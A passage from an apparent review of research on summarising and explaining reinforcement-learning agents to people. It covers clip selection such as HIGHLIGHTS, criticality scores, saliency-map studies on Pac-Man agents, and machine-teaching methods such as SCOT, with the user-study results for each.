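| Clips shown | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
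| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| One of each | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Viewers who saw frequent situations judged well which agents could reach advanced levels but judged poorly which ones needed help, while infrequent situations had the opposite effect. Showing both kinds of situation worked well for both questions. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that a summary should include both extremes, though the table does not support this in every case, since clips of high-certainty moments alone did slightly better than a mixture of high- and low-certainty ones.

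The results for individual agents make a stronger case for showing both extremes. Maxima gave viewers an accurate idea of where the optimized agent needed practice (0.01), but not of where the high-vision agent did (0.47). Minima were accurate for the high-vision agent (0.08) but not for the optimized agent (0.35). Showing only good moments hid the weaknesses of the flawed high-vision agent, while showing only bad moments made the capable optimized agent look worse than it was.

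No summary made the fear-water agent's problem clear. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was that it would not jump onto the logs in the river. The scores for this question are hard to interpret because the researchers measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each region. The agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and a viewer who correctly said it needed practice there would have made the score worse.

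The summary with one clip of each kind produced some of the least accurate judgments and the lowest confidence. Half of its clips showed adverse, rare or uncertain moments, and viewers could not tell why the program had chosen each one. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding short descriptions. The single sequence produced the highest confidence and fairly accurate judgments, perhaps because viewers could watch the agent get from a difficulty to a goal.

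### When one mistake is harmless but several are not

Scores based on Q-values measure how much a single wrong action lowers the agent's expected return. In Pong, a wrong move while the ball is far away does no harm, because the agent has time to correct it. Ten wrong moves in a row might lose the point, but a score based on one move does not account for this.

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define the true criticality of a moment as the reward an agent would lose, on average, by acting randomly for n steps:

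c(t, n) = E[R if the agent follows its policy] − E[R if it acts randomly for n steps from time t].

For n = 1, this equals the highest-minus-average score if the Q-values are accurate and the agent always takes its best action. For larger n, computing it requires saving the state and replaying the game from there many times with different random actions. This is usually too slow to do while an agent is operating, so Grushin and colleagues measured how well a quick single-state score predicts the result.

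They used this to calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions an agent can take before its expected loss is likely to exceed a chosen limit. In the Atari game Beamrider, a supervisor who watched only the 5% of moments with the smallest margins could have been present for 47% of one agent's losses. The researchers also suggest using such scores to direct developers to important moments in a long recording, much as a policy summary does.

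### Scoring whole trajectories

Averaging a single-state score over a whole run does not solve the problem, as Clifford and colleagues found when their top-ranked moon landings all lasted until the time limit. They improved the ranking by multiplying each state's highest-minus-lowest score by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal:

I(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × |V(s)/V(s_final)|,

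where τ is the trajectory, |τ| is its length and s_final is the goal state. The five top-ranked runs then lasted 319 steps on average instead of 1,000, and their average reward rose from 117 to 207. Multiplying by a measure of how decisive the policy was, based on entropy, helped much less. Those runs averaged 871 steps and a reward of 121.

Clifford and colleagues also checked whether the agent could have done better than it did in the selected runs. At each state, they made it take a different action and then let it follow its policy to the end. Every alternative to the run chosen with the new score earned less than that run, while some alternatives to the run chosen with the old score earned more.

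The method is good at finding successful runs among the many that an agent produces during training, but a viewer who saw only those runs would learn little about the agent's failures. The method is also less useful for a fully trained agent, whose runs tend to be nearly identical in quality. It was not tested on viewers.

### Decisions that depend on each other

A good trajectory can still leave the viewer wondering why the agent took an early action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that existing summary methods do not look for moments when an agent's goal changes, moments when an outside event disrupts its plan, or decisions that make sense only because of later ones.

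*Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) describes a maze with a long path to the target and a key, slightly off the path, that opens a door to a shortcut. A score based on a single state might not pick out the step toward the key, because an agent that steps the wrong way can step back and lose only two moves. Many other wrong steps in the maze lose the same number. A short clip might also end before the agent reaches the door, making the trip to the key look like a pointless detour.

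To find such connections, they rule out the later decision and have the agent plan again. The strategic link score is the resulting drop in the probability of the earlier decision:

link = π(a|s) − π′(a|s),

where π is the original policy and π′ is the policy the agent would adopt if the later decision were unavailable. When they blocked the door, the agent no longer fetched the key. When they blocked an unrelated move, it still did. In a maze with two keys that opened separate shortcuts, the decisions to fetch them were not linked to each other. They were linked when a single shortcut required both keys.

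Another of their examples shows why watching an agent cannot always reveal these links. Two agents each make two moves, and a safe move always earns 1. The first agent can instead accept 0.5 on its first move for the chance to earn 2.5 on its second. The second agent can earn 1.5 on each move by taking the same actions. Both agents avoid the safe move twice and earn 3, so complete recordings of the two would look identical.

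The two agents act differently if the better option on the second move disappears. The first agent would then earn only 1.5 by starting the same way, so it plays safe from the beginning and earns 2. The second agent would still earn 2.5 with its original first move, so it keeps that move. The link score is 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

The method can also be used on planners without Q-values. In a traffic simulation, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez closed a road at the last of ten junctions and observed where drivers left it. Apart from those forced off at the closure, drivers mostly changed their route at the ninth junction, where the share staying on the road fell by 25 percentage points. The best cooperative response would have been to leave at the first junction. *Strategically-Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Raedler and colleagues, 2026)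 extended the work to chess and to simulations of healthcare and crisis negotiation.

Finding links takes more work than scoring states, because the agent has to plan again for every later decision that the researchers rule out. If they have only recordings of its behavior, they must first infer what reward the agent pursues. The score can miss a link when an early decision serves more than one purpose. If a key opens two equally good shortcuts, the agent still has a reason to fetch the key when either one is blocked, so both link scores are zero.

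## What viewers inferred about Pac-Man agents with different goals

The three Pac-Man agents in Amir and Amir's experiments had the same goal and differed only in how long they had trained. People could pick the better one by judging its skill, without knowing its goal. Huber and colleagues trained agents with different goals and asked people to identify each agent's goal. They also tested whether marking the parts of the screen that influenced the agent's decisions helped people do this.

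### Three agents with different rewards

In the Atari version of the game, an ordinary pellet is worth 10 points, a power pellet 50 and a cherry 100. The ghosts turn blue while Pac-Man can eat them, and he scores 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points for eating them one after another. The researchers gave each agent a different reward:

- The regular agent's reward was the increase in the game score.
- The power-pellet agent earned a reward only for eating power pellets.
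- The ghost-fearing agent had the same reward as the regular agent, plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

These agents are harder to tell apart than you might expect from their names. All three have a reason to avoid ghosts, because getting caught would lose them future rewards. The power-pellet agent also has to eat ordinary pellets, since at least one lies directly in front of each power pellet. A clip of Pac-Man eating pellets and keeping away from a ghost could therefore come from any of them.

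### Choosing clips for a deep network

These agents used a deep neural network whose input was the last four frames of the screen, each reduced to 84 × 84 gray pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. Amir and Amir's agents used seven features of the game instead.

Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant of HIGHLIGHTS that selects varied clips. They scored each state's importance by the gap between its highest and second-highest Q-values. To save computing time, they recorded 10,000 steps of play by each agent and chose the clips afterward. The program went through the recorded states from most to least important, adding a state only if it differed enough from those already in the summary. Because it started with the highest score, it could not miss a peak in importance the way the original program can.

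The researchers compared states pixel by pixel to decide what counted as different enough. They drew 1,000 states at random, calculated the distance between every pair, and set the cutoff at the 3rd percentile of those distances because this left no obvious duplicates in the summaries. Pixel distance is a crude measure, since a nearly empty maze can look very different from a full one even if Pac-Man faces the same choice in both.

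Each summary had five clips. Each clip showed an important state, the 10 states before it and the 10 after it. The videos hid the score.

### How the saliency maps worked

The saliency maps in this study were heat maps laid over the video to mark the most influential pixels. Huber and colleagues made them with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and works backward through the network. Each neuron's share of the value, called its relevance, passes to the neurons that fed into it. The total stays the same in every layer:

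Σⱼ Rⱼ(layer l) = Σₖ Rₖ(layer l + 1) = Q(s, a),

where Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. By the last step, the method has divided the whole Q-value among the pixels.

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 5, 3 and 2. The usual rule passes 5, 3 and 2 to those inputs, and in Pac-Man it marks almost everything on the screen. In most of the layers that process the image, Huber and colleagues instead passed all 10 to the largest contributor. Their maps marked a smaller area, mostly around Pac-Man, and they colored this area green in the videos.

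They also replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, to check whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. The maps changed but were not sensitive enough to the final layers, which turn image features into a value for each action. The maps therefore hardly distinguished one action from another. Such a map can show where the relevant information was, but not why the agent went left instead of right.

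### The four groups and their tasks

The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned them to four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw random clips, one with saliency maps and one without. The other two saw clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, again one with maps and one without. The researchers used ten sets of random clips so that the result would not depend on one unusually good or bad set. They used only one set of selected clips for each agent, so the findings about selected clips are based on five clips per agent.

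All participants played the game and passed a quiz before starting. In the strategy task, they watched one agent at a time, described its strategy, and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it from a list of six: Pac-Man, ordinary pellets, power pellets, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. In the comparison task, as in Amir and Amir's experiments, they chose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

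An object added a point if it was connected to the agent's goal. Pac-Man also added a point for every agent, because the researchers considered his position the agents' main source of information. Objects unrelated to the agent's reward subtracted a point, and objects that brought a reward but were not the agent's focus subtracted half a point.

An independent coder identified 67 ideas in the viewers' written descriptions, and the researchers combined these into 16 themes. They scored each theme as right, wrong or neutral for each agent, based on descriptions of the agents' strategies that two of them had written before the study. Viewers earned a point for saying that the power-pellet agent ignored ghosts, but nothing for saying that it ate ordinary pellets, which was true but only a by-product of its strategy. Because nobody can look up a neural network's strategy directly, the answer key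 was the researchers' own judgment, informed by the rewards they had chosen.

The table gives the average object score summed over the three agents, the share of correct comparisons, and satisfaction (on a scale from 1 to 5) with the videos in the strategy task. It leaves out people who had not watched enough of the videos (five in the strategy task and 11 in the comparison task).

| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Correct comparisons | Satisfaction |
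| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

### What the choice of clips contributed

Huber and colleagues report effect sizes as rank-biserial correlations, which compare two groups by matching each person in one with each person in the other. The correlation is the share of all possible pairs in which the person from the first group scored higher, minus the share in which the person from the second group did. It is 0 if neither group tends to score higher and 1 if everyone in the first group scored higher than everyone in the second. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.34 means that the person from the first group scored higher in 67% of the pairs.

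Selected clips improved the object score over random clips, with an effect size of 0.34 without maps (p = 0.008) and 0.58 with maps (p = 0.00003). The effect was larger with maps because the score for random clips fell by half, while the score for selected clips hardly changed.

The improvement came from recognizing goals, as people who saw selected clips more often named the power pellets or blue ghosts that an agent was after. One participant wrote that Pac-Man "wanted those ghosts!" Random clips show fewer of these pursuits because an agent spends much of its time moving through corridors.

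Selected clips also helped people choose the better agent when there were no maps (effect size 0.30, p = 0.014). People who saw random clips were right 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With maps, the effect of selected clips was smaller (0.13) and not statistically significant.

### What the maps contributed

The evidence for the maps is much weaker. Huber and colleagues ran nine tests of whether maps improved scores or satisfaction, and none was statistically significant. Two had p-values below 0.1, but chance alone would produce about one such result in nine tests.

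In the comparison task, people who saw random clips answered correctly 65% of the time with maps and 54% without them (effect size 0.21, p = 0.062). They seldom mentioned the maps when explaining their choices, so it is unclear how the maps would have helped.

The other was in the written descriptions, where maps raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13 among people who saw selected clips (effect size 0.195, p = 0.088). Most of this gain came from people who noticed that the agent relied on the area around Pac-Man. The answer key gave a point for that observation for all three agents, so a viewer could earn it by reporting where the green was, without knowing any agent's goal.

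Huber and colleagues conclude that the maps helped people see what an agent attends to, while the selected clips helped them see its goals. They point to a similar result by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), who tested explanations of an agent in a simple strategy game on 124 people. The gain from maps alone fell just short of significance there too (p = 0.086). People's understanding improved significantly when they had both maps and bars showing the types of reward the agent expected. Anderson and colleagues picked meaningful states by hand, which may be why maps showed some benefit in their study but not with random clips.

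### Where viewers went wrong

In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good when its map had green areas all over the screen, because they assumed it was taking more information into account. That assumption is reasonable for a human player, who can look around on purpose, but here the widespread green was a sign that a poorly trained agent had not yet learned which information mattered. A participant in the main study was unsure whether to prefer an AI that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area.

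The low object score for random clips with maps may have a similar cause. A map marks what influenced a decision, which may not be what the agent is trying to reach. The power-pellet agent's maps mostly highlighted Pac-Man's surroundings, so a viewer who looked for the agent's goal in the green area could easily choose the wrong object. However, Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps raised the score, so the drop could be due to chance.

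Towers and colleagues found stronger evidence of this problem in their Ms. Pac-Man study. With saliency maps, people identified the agent's goal 22.5% of the time, slightly less often than they would have by guessing. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were that its goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks treat different parts of the screen as important for a given goal.

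Their maps were still images, which casts doubt on Huber and colleagues' idea that moving maps might be too hard to follow. If motion were the main problem, people should have done better with still images. One of Huber and colleagues' participants did complain, though, that the green area needed to be "bigger or more prominent."

Experience with AI may matter more. In Huber and colleagues' study, 19 participants had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those who saw selected clips with maps averaged 2.5 correct answers out of 3 in the comparison task, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the same clips without maps. Each group had just four or five people, so this is only a hint that maps are better suited to developers than to the public.

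Even an expert can't assume that a saliency map shows how an agent decides. In *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huber (2024) compared five other ways of making saliency maps for Atari agents, and none did well on every test of whether its maps matched the agent's reasoning. In Pac-Man, most of the methods often marked the score display as relevant, while one never did in the maps he examined. The score indicates well how the game is going but doesn't help choose the next move, so the methods were measuring different things. Huber warns that researchers who adjust a method until its maps look sensible may end up with convincing maps that don't match how the agent decides.

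### What confidence and satisfaction missed

Average confidence was similar in all four groups, although their scores differed. The group that saw selected clips without maps was slightly more confident in the strategy task. It also gave the most explanations that lacked any real justification, an average of 0.66 per person compared with 0.38 in the next-highest group.

Satisfaction was a better indicator of how well people did, but only when comparing selected clips with random ones. In the strategy task, people were more satisfied with selected clips than with random ones, without maps (p = 0.021) and with them (p = 0.035). But when maps were added to random clips, satisfaction barely changed (3.17 to 3.12), while the object score fell from 1.50 to 0.73. In the comparison task, selected clips without maps improved accuracy but did not significantly change satisfaction.

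Pierson found a similar gap in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, a study in which 232 people answered questions about Ms. Pac-Man agents using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, explanations built from data about the agents' play, or both. The data-based explanations led to more correct answers, but participants' reported trust did not directly correlate with how well they did.

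### Showing expected rewards instead of maps

Septon and colleagues replaced the saliency maps with bars that divided an agent's Q-value into the rewards it expected from each source, such as ordinary pellets, power pellets and blue ghosts. They asked 127 people about the highway agents described earlier and 159 about three Pac-Man agents. Without the bars, selected clips helped people identify the agents' priorities in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the highway. With the bars, selecting the states made no significant overall difference in either study, and bars on random states worked better than selected clips without bars. The bars were shown with still images instead of video, which may account for some of that advantage. Selection seemed to help most when an agent's priorities were close. One Pac-Man agent valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pellets, and 31% of people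 recognized this with bars on selected states, compared with 20% with bars on random states. Neither result was better than guessing, because people chose from three answers, one of which was that the agent valued both equally.

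## Choosing driving examples that teach a robot's objective

Machine teaching selects examples by what a viewer would infer from them, whereas HIGHLIGHTS selects moments that matter to the agent, whether or not they reveal its goal. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used machine teaching in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* to teach people the driving style of a simulated car. Three of them co-wrote the paper on critical states the following year.

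They reasoned that someone who understands what a car is trying to achieve can predict how it will drive in new traffic. A clip of a car alone on a highway doesn't help people learn its objective, because the car would keep its lane and speed however much it valued safety. A clip of the car speeding up to merge in front of another one is more useful, because it shows that the car will accept a small gap to save time.

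### How a clip changes a viewer's belief

Huang and colleagues write the car's reward as a weighted sum of features of its trajectory:

R(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … = w · φ(ξ),

where ξ is the trajectory, each φ measures one feature, and each weight w gives that feature's importance. There were five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The viewer knows the features but not the weights, and has to work backward from the driving to the weights. This kind of inference is called inverse reinforcement learning.

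The researchers model the viewer's belief with Bayes' rule. After n clips,

P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) × P(ξ₁ | w) × … × P(ξₙ | w).

P(w) is the probability the viewer assigned to those weights beforehand, and P(ξ | w) is the probability the viewer assigns to a car with those weights driving this way.

Suppose a viewer thinks the car is equally likely to be bold or cautious, and expects a bold car to merge in front 90% of the time and a cautious one 10%. One clip of the car merging in front raises the viewer's belief that it is bold from 50% to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. A clip of the car on an empty road would instead leave the belief at 50%, because both kinds of car would drive the same way there.

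The selection program has the true weights. It first picks the traffic situation in which the car's behavior would most increase the probability that the viewer assigns to those weights. It picks each later situation the same way, taking the earlier ones into account. It stops after ten clips, or sooner if no other clip would help.

### Exact and approximate viewers

The formula does not specify how a viewer judges P(ξ | w). A viewer who makes exact inferences sets it to 1 if the trajectory is the best possible one for those weights and to 0 otherwise, so each clip eliminates every set of weights that would have produced even slightly different driving. The program needed only one clip for such a viewer, because it found a situation in which every wrong set of weights led to a slightly different path.

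No person can do this by eye. Huang and colleagues therefore built models of viewers who make approximate inferences, which compare the path in the clip with the path that a car with the candidate weights would have taken. The models differ in two ways. One is how they measure the distance d between the two paths:

| Distance | When two paths count as close |
| --- | --- |
| Reward-based | They earn nearly the same reward under the candidate weights |
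| Euclidean | The car is in nearly the same state at each time step |
| Strategy-based | They follow the same general plan, such as merging in front |

The models also differ in how the distance d changes the viewer's belief. In the deterministic models, the viewer eliminates the candidate weights if d exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise leaves their probability unchanged. In the probabilistic models, the viewer multiplies their probability by e^(−λd), so it shrinks but never reaches zero. With τ = 3 and λ = 0.5, a deterministic viewer keeps a candidate at distance 2 and eliminates one at distance 4, while a probabilistic viewer multiplies their probabilities by 0.37 and 0.14, respectively.

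Two effects and three distances make six models, but only five are distinct. The strategy-based distance is always zero or infinite, so both effects give the same result with it.

The researchers assumed that people benefit from seeing several examples, so they chose the values of τ and λ that made the program select the most examples. They did not fit these values to data from people.

### The driving study

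The simulator had 21,216 traffic situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In three kinds of situation, the car had to choose between two strategies:

- When merging, it could go in front of the other car or behind it.
- When the car ahead was in its way, it could stay behind or change lanes to pass.
- When another car was tailgating it, it could change lanes or speed up.

In the remaining situations, the other car made no difference. The researchers weighted the robot car's objective so that the car was not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

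The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them among six conditions, one for each of the five approximate models and one for exact inference. Thirty people failed an attention check, which left 161. Participants watched the clips chosen for their condition, then saw six new situations, one for each strategy. For each situation they saw four possible trajectories, two per strategy, and picked the one that best matched the car's driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was that rating if they were right and minus that rating if they were wrong.

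Clips chosen by the model with the Euclidean distance and the deterministic effect scored best, and significantly better than the single clip chosen for exact inference (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues used the same scores to identify this model as the best of the five, which makes a significant difference easier to find. Most of the other approximate models did little better than exact inference. The choice of distance had a marginal effect (p = 0.07), with the reward-based distance doing worst. The choice between the deterministic and probabilistic effects made no detectable difference.

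More clips did not help by themselves. The correlation between the number of clips and performance was 0.03.

The researchers then showed another 33 people eight randomly chosen situations, to represent someone who watches the car in whatever traffic it meets. People who saw the best model's clips scored higher than this group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The clip chosen for exact inference seemed to do worse than the random ones, so a clip that is ideal for the simulated learner can still teach a person very little.

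### When a true example teaches the wrong lesson

Huang and colleagues found that people did well on a strategy if they had seen an example of it. People who had seen only the opposite strategy did worse than those who had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car merge in front of another car tended to conclude that it always did so.

A viewer who reasoned about weights would not make this mistake. Merging in front shows that the car accepts some risk to save time, but it will still drop back if the gap is small enough. The participants seem to have learned a simpler rule, that the car repeats the same maneuver in the same kind of situation.

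The researchers therefore changed the program so that, once further clips would teach little about the weights, it added clips of any strategies it had not yet shown. They tested this on 63 more people, some of whom saw the best model's clips with this addition, while the others saw one random clip of each strategy. The first group did significantly better than people who had seen purely random clips (p = 0.049), but the second did not (p = 0.159). The first result is weak evidence because it is so close to the usual 0.05 cutoff and the study made many comparisons, which Huang and colleagues note they did not correct for.

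They also warn that inference about rewards does not fully explain how people extrapolate. People may partly copy what they have seen, or consider features that the model leaves out. They may also guess the robot's strategy before its exact path, in which case they would need an example of each strategy.

### Finding the fewest examples with SCOT

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) introduces Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), a method for finding how many examples a viewer would need if they reasoned exactly. SCOT treats every choice the agent makes as evidence against some of the possible weights.

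Consider a robot that collects cans, worth w₁ each, and bottles, worth w₂ each. In one room, it can follow a route with three cans and one bottle or a route with one can and two bottles. The feature totals are (3, 1) and (1, 2). If the robot chooses the first route, that route must be worth at least as much to it:

3w₁ + w₂ ≥ w₁ + 2w₂, so 2w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0.

In another room, it chooses (1, 3) over (2, 1):

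w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 2w₁ + w₂, so 2w₂ − w₁ ≥ 0.

The first choice implies that a can is worth at least half as much as a bottle, and the second that it is worth at most twice as much. If both weights are positive, w₁/w₂ lies between 0.5 and 2.

The viewer can use these two clips to predict choices that neither clip shows. For example, the robot will take five cans over two bottles, since five cans are worth at least two and a half bottles, so a clip of that choice would add nothing. But the viewer cannot tell whether the robot would prefer two cans and a bottle to one can and two bottles, because that depends on which item is worth more.

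If that choice comes up somewhere in the building, SCOT will choose examples from which the robot's preference can be inferred. Suppose the robot takes the two cans and a bottle, which implies that w₁ is at least w₂. Two clips are still enough, but a clip of this choice replaces the clip of the first room, because a can worth at least as much as a bottle is also worth at least half as much.

SCOT does this for a whole environment:

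1. It calculates the agent's best policy and, for each action in each state, the feature totals to expect if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy.
2. It compares the best action in each state with the alternatives, as in the two rooms, and lists the resulting constraints. The weights that satisfy all of them are the ones for which the policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum call this set the behavioral equivalence class.
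3. It removes every constraint that the others already imply.
4. It simulates trajectories from each possible starting state and notes which of the remaining constraints each one imposes.
5. It picks the trajectory that imposes the most constraints, then the one that adds the most new ones, and continues until it has covered them all.

The last step is greedy, so it can use more trajectories than necessary. Suppose there are six constraints and three trajectories, which impose constraints 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 2 to 5. The first two trajectories are enough, but SCOT starts with the third because it imposes four constraints, and then needs both of the others. Guaranteeing the smallest set could take far too long in a large environment. Brown and Niekum prove that the greedy method is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, which means that the trajectories it has picked at any point impose at least 63% as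 many constraints as the best set of the same size.

They compared SCOT with an earlier method that keeps adding examples to shrink the volume of the remaining possible weights. The learner was a program, and the environments were 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each example was a single state and action.

| Method | Examples | States where the learner chose wrongly | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
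| Shrinking the volume | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 seconds |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.97 seconds |

The older method stopped too soon if it showed two equally good actions in the same state. The two constraints together forced an exact equality between weights. The set of weights that satisfy an equality has no volume, so the method treated the problem as solved even though many possible weights remained.

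A short summary may contain too few examples to teach a learner how to act. In the table, even a learner that made no reasoning mistakes needed about 17 well-chosen examples to learn how to act in a small grid.

### What the constraints assume

The constraints are valid only if the agent chooses well by its own standards, and many of the agents that people most need to understand are poorly trained and often choose badly. Suppose cans and bottles are both worth 1, but the robot makes a mistake in the first room and takes one can and two bottles. An exact learner will conclude that a bottle is worth at least twice as much as a can, and will permanently rule out the true weights. A learner that uses the probabilistic models in the driving study can recover from such a mistake, because no single clip can reduce a candidate's probability to zero.

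The viewer also has to consider the right features. If the robot avoids wet floors and the viewer has not considered wetness, a detour around a puddle will look like a preference for whatever lies along the detour. The viewer could then make bad predictions about the robot's behavior in dry rooms, even with perfect reasoning.

The environment also limits what examples can teach. If a building contains only cans, no number of clips from it will show what a bottle is worth. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave several rewards possible, and that these may lead to different behavior elsewhere. Their extension of SCOT first picks environments that together reveal all the constraints available in the training set, then picks examples within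 them. In a test on grids with different layouts, it needed demonstrations from only about four layouts on average, and the learner, again a program, then acted optimally in layouts it had never seen.

### Starting from what the viewer already believes

SCOT selects the same examples for everyone, but a clip that surprises one person may only confirm what another expected. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025), in a short paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025*, therefore select examples according to the viewer's current beliefs. Their program represents these beliefs as a sample of rewards that the viewer considers plausible, and scores each state and action by the ratio

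P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, R) over the sampled rewards,

where R* is the agent's true reward. The top of the fraction is how likely the agent is to take the action. The bottom is how likely the viewer thinks it is. If the agent turns left 90% of the time at a junction and the viewer expects it to do so 30% of the time, the score is 3. If the viewer already expects 90%, the score is 1.

Because a surprising moment may lie several steps away, the program plans a whole sequence of actions to get the highest total score, with later steps counting for less. It also works with a continuous range of rewards, whereas Huang and colleagues' program in the driving study used a list of candidates.

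Scoring examples by a ratio can favor unusual behavior. An action that the agent takes 5% of the time scores 10 if the viewer expects it 0.5% of the time, which is higher than the score for the usual left turn. This problem is smaller for an agent that nearly always takes its best action. Choudhury and colleagues report that their examples brought the simulated viewer's beliefs closer to the true reward in a grid with three goals, but they have not yet tested the method on people.

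Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) tested a similar idea on people in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They chose demonstrations that differed strongly from what the learner would expect the robot to do. In their user study, this improved people's performance on difficult tests but lowered it on easy ones. They later suggested that the lessons had moved past the early ideas too quickly. A program that only estimates what someone has learned cannot detect that they have fallen behind.

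*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) addressed this by testing people as they learn. In one of its two tasks, a robot delivers a package and avoids mud if the detour is short enough. A clip of the robot taking two extra steps to avoid the mud shows that the penalty for crossing mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps. A clip of it driving through mud instead of taking a longer detour sets an upper limit on the mud penalty. The program then asks the viewer to predict the robot's path somewhere new. A wrong answer shows which limit the viewer has missed, and the program responds with the correct path, another clip and another test.

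Throughout the lesson, the program keeps many guesses about the weights the viewer has in mind. After each clip or answer, it gives less importance to the guesses that conflict with that clip or answer. It relies mainly on the rest to predict what the viewer would probably expect in a new situation.

The study's 206 participants learned about both robots and then predicted their paths in new environments. Lee and colleagues measured regret, or how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the robot's best one. Average regret was 0.42 for people who saw a fixed set of clips and 0.24 for those who had the full lesson with tests and extra clips, a 43% reduction (p = 0.027). A third group took tests and saw the correct answers but got no extra clips. Its average regret was 0.29, which did not differ significantly from that of either other group.

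The median number of clips and tests was the same in all three groups, so the full lesson's advantage did not come simply from giving people more to look at. Most of that advantage came from the harder task, in which the robot could ride a skateboard. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups. The researchers told all participants which features affected the reward, whereas viewers of an ordinary summary often have to discover these for themselves.

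All of these methods assume that people try to infer the reward behind the behavior. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) checked this by asking 25 people to explain their predictions about the same two kinds of robot. Fifteen reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and generally predicted better than the others. Only two mainly copied earlier examples, and most of the rest restated the task or described how well they understood it. The groups are small, and being asked for reasons may have led people to think more about rewards. The drivers' errors in Huang and colleagues' study looked more like copying. Lage and colleagues tested what happens when a summary is designed for people who infer rewards but its viewers copy examples, or the reverse.

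## Predicting actions in unshown states: the HIV and gridworld study

Lage and colleagues wrote two programs to stand in for viewers. One infers a reward from the examples and plans how to earn it, and the other copies what the agent did in similar states. They designed summaries for each program, then showed the summaries to people.

### One policy, two best summaries

Lage and colleagues define the best summary as the set T of k state-action pairs that achieves

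max ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), subject to |T| = k.

Here π* is the agent's true policy, M is the learner the researchers assume, and π̂(T, M) is the policy this learner would reconstruct from the examples in T. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

Because M appears in the formula, the best examples depend on who is watching. If a robot collects cans and bottles, a viewer who infers rewards learns most from a close choice between a can and a bottle, since it narrows down what each is worth, while a viewer who copies learns more from an ordinary situation that resembles many others.

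For the learner that infers rewards, the researchers selected trajectories with SCOT, the set-cover method described earlier, and adjusted the number of trajectories to fit the budget. For the learner that copies, they had to develop a new selection method. They had some reason to think people might reason like the second learner, since one theory in psychology holds that people classify a new object by comparing it with objects they remember.

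### How the imitation learner fills the gaps

The imitation learner is a method that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed for sorting data when only a few items have labels. In a policy summary, the items are states and the labels are actions. With two possible actions, it works like this:

1. Every state becomes a point in a graph. The connection between states i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger the more similar they are.
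2. Each shown state gets a fixed value: 1 if the agent took the first action there and 0 if it took the second.
3. Each unshown state gets the weighted average of its neighbors' values, f(j) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ f(i) / Σᵢ wᵢⱼ. The program solves these equations together, because many of the neighbors are unshown too.
4. The program predicts the first action wherever the value is above 0.5.

With more than two actions, it repeats the calculation for each one against all the others.

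Suppose a summary shows patient A, who got a drug, and patient D, who did not. Patients B and C are not in the summary. The similarity is 0.6 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, 0.2 between C and D, and 0 for every other pair. The values are then

f(B) = (0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6) / 1.2 = 0.8
f(C) = (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.8 = 0.6,

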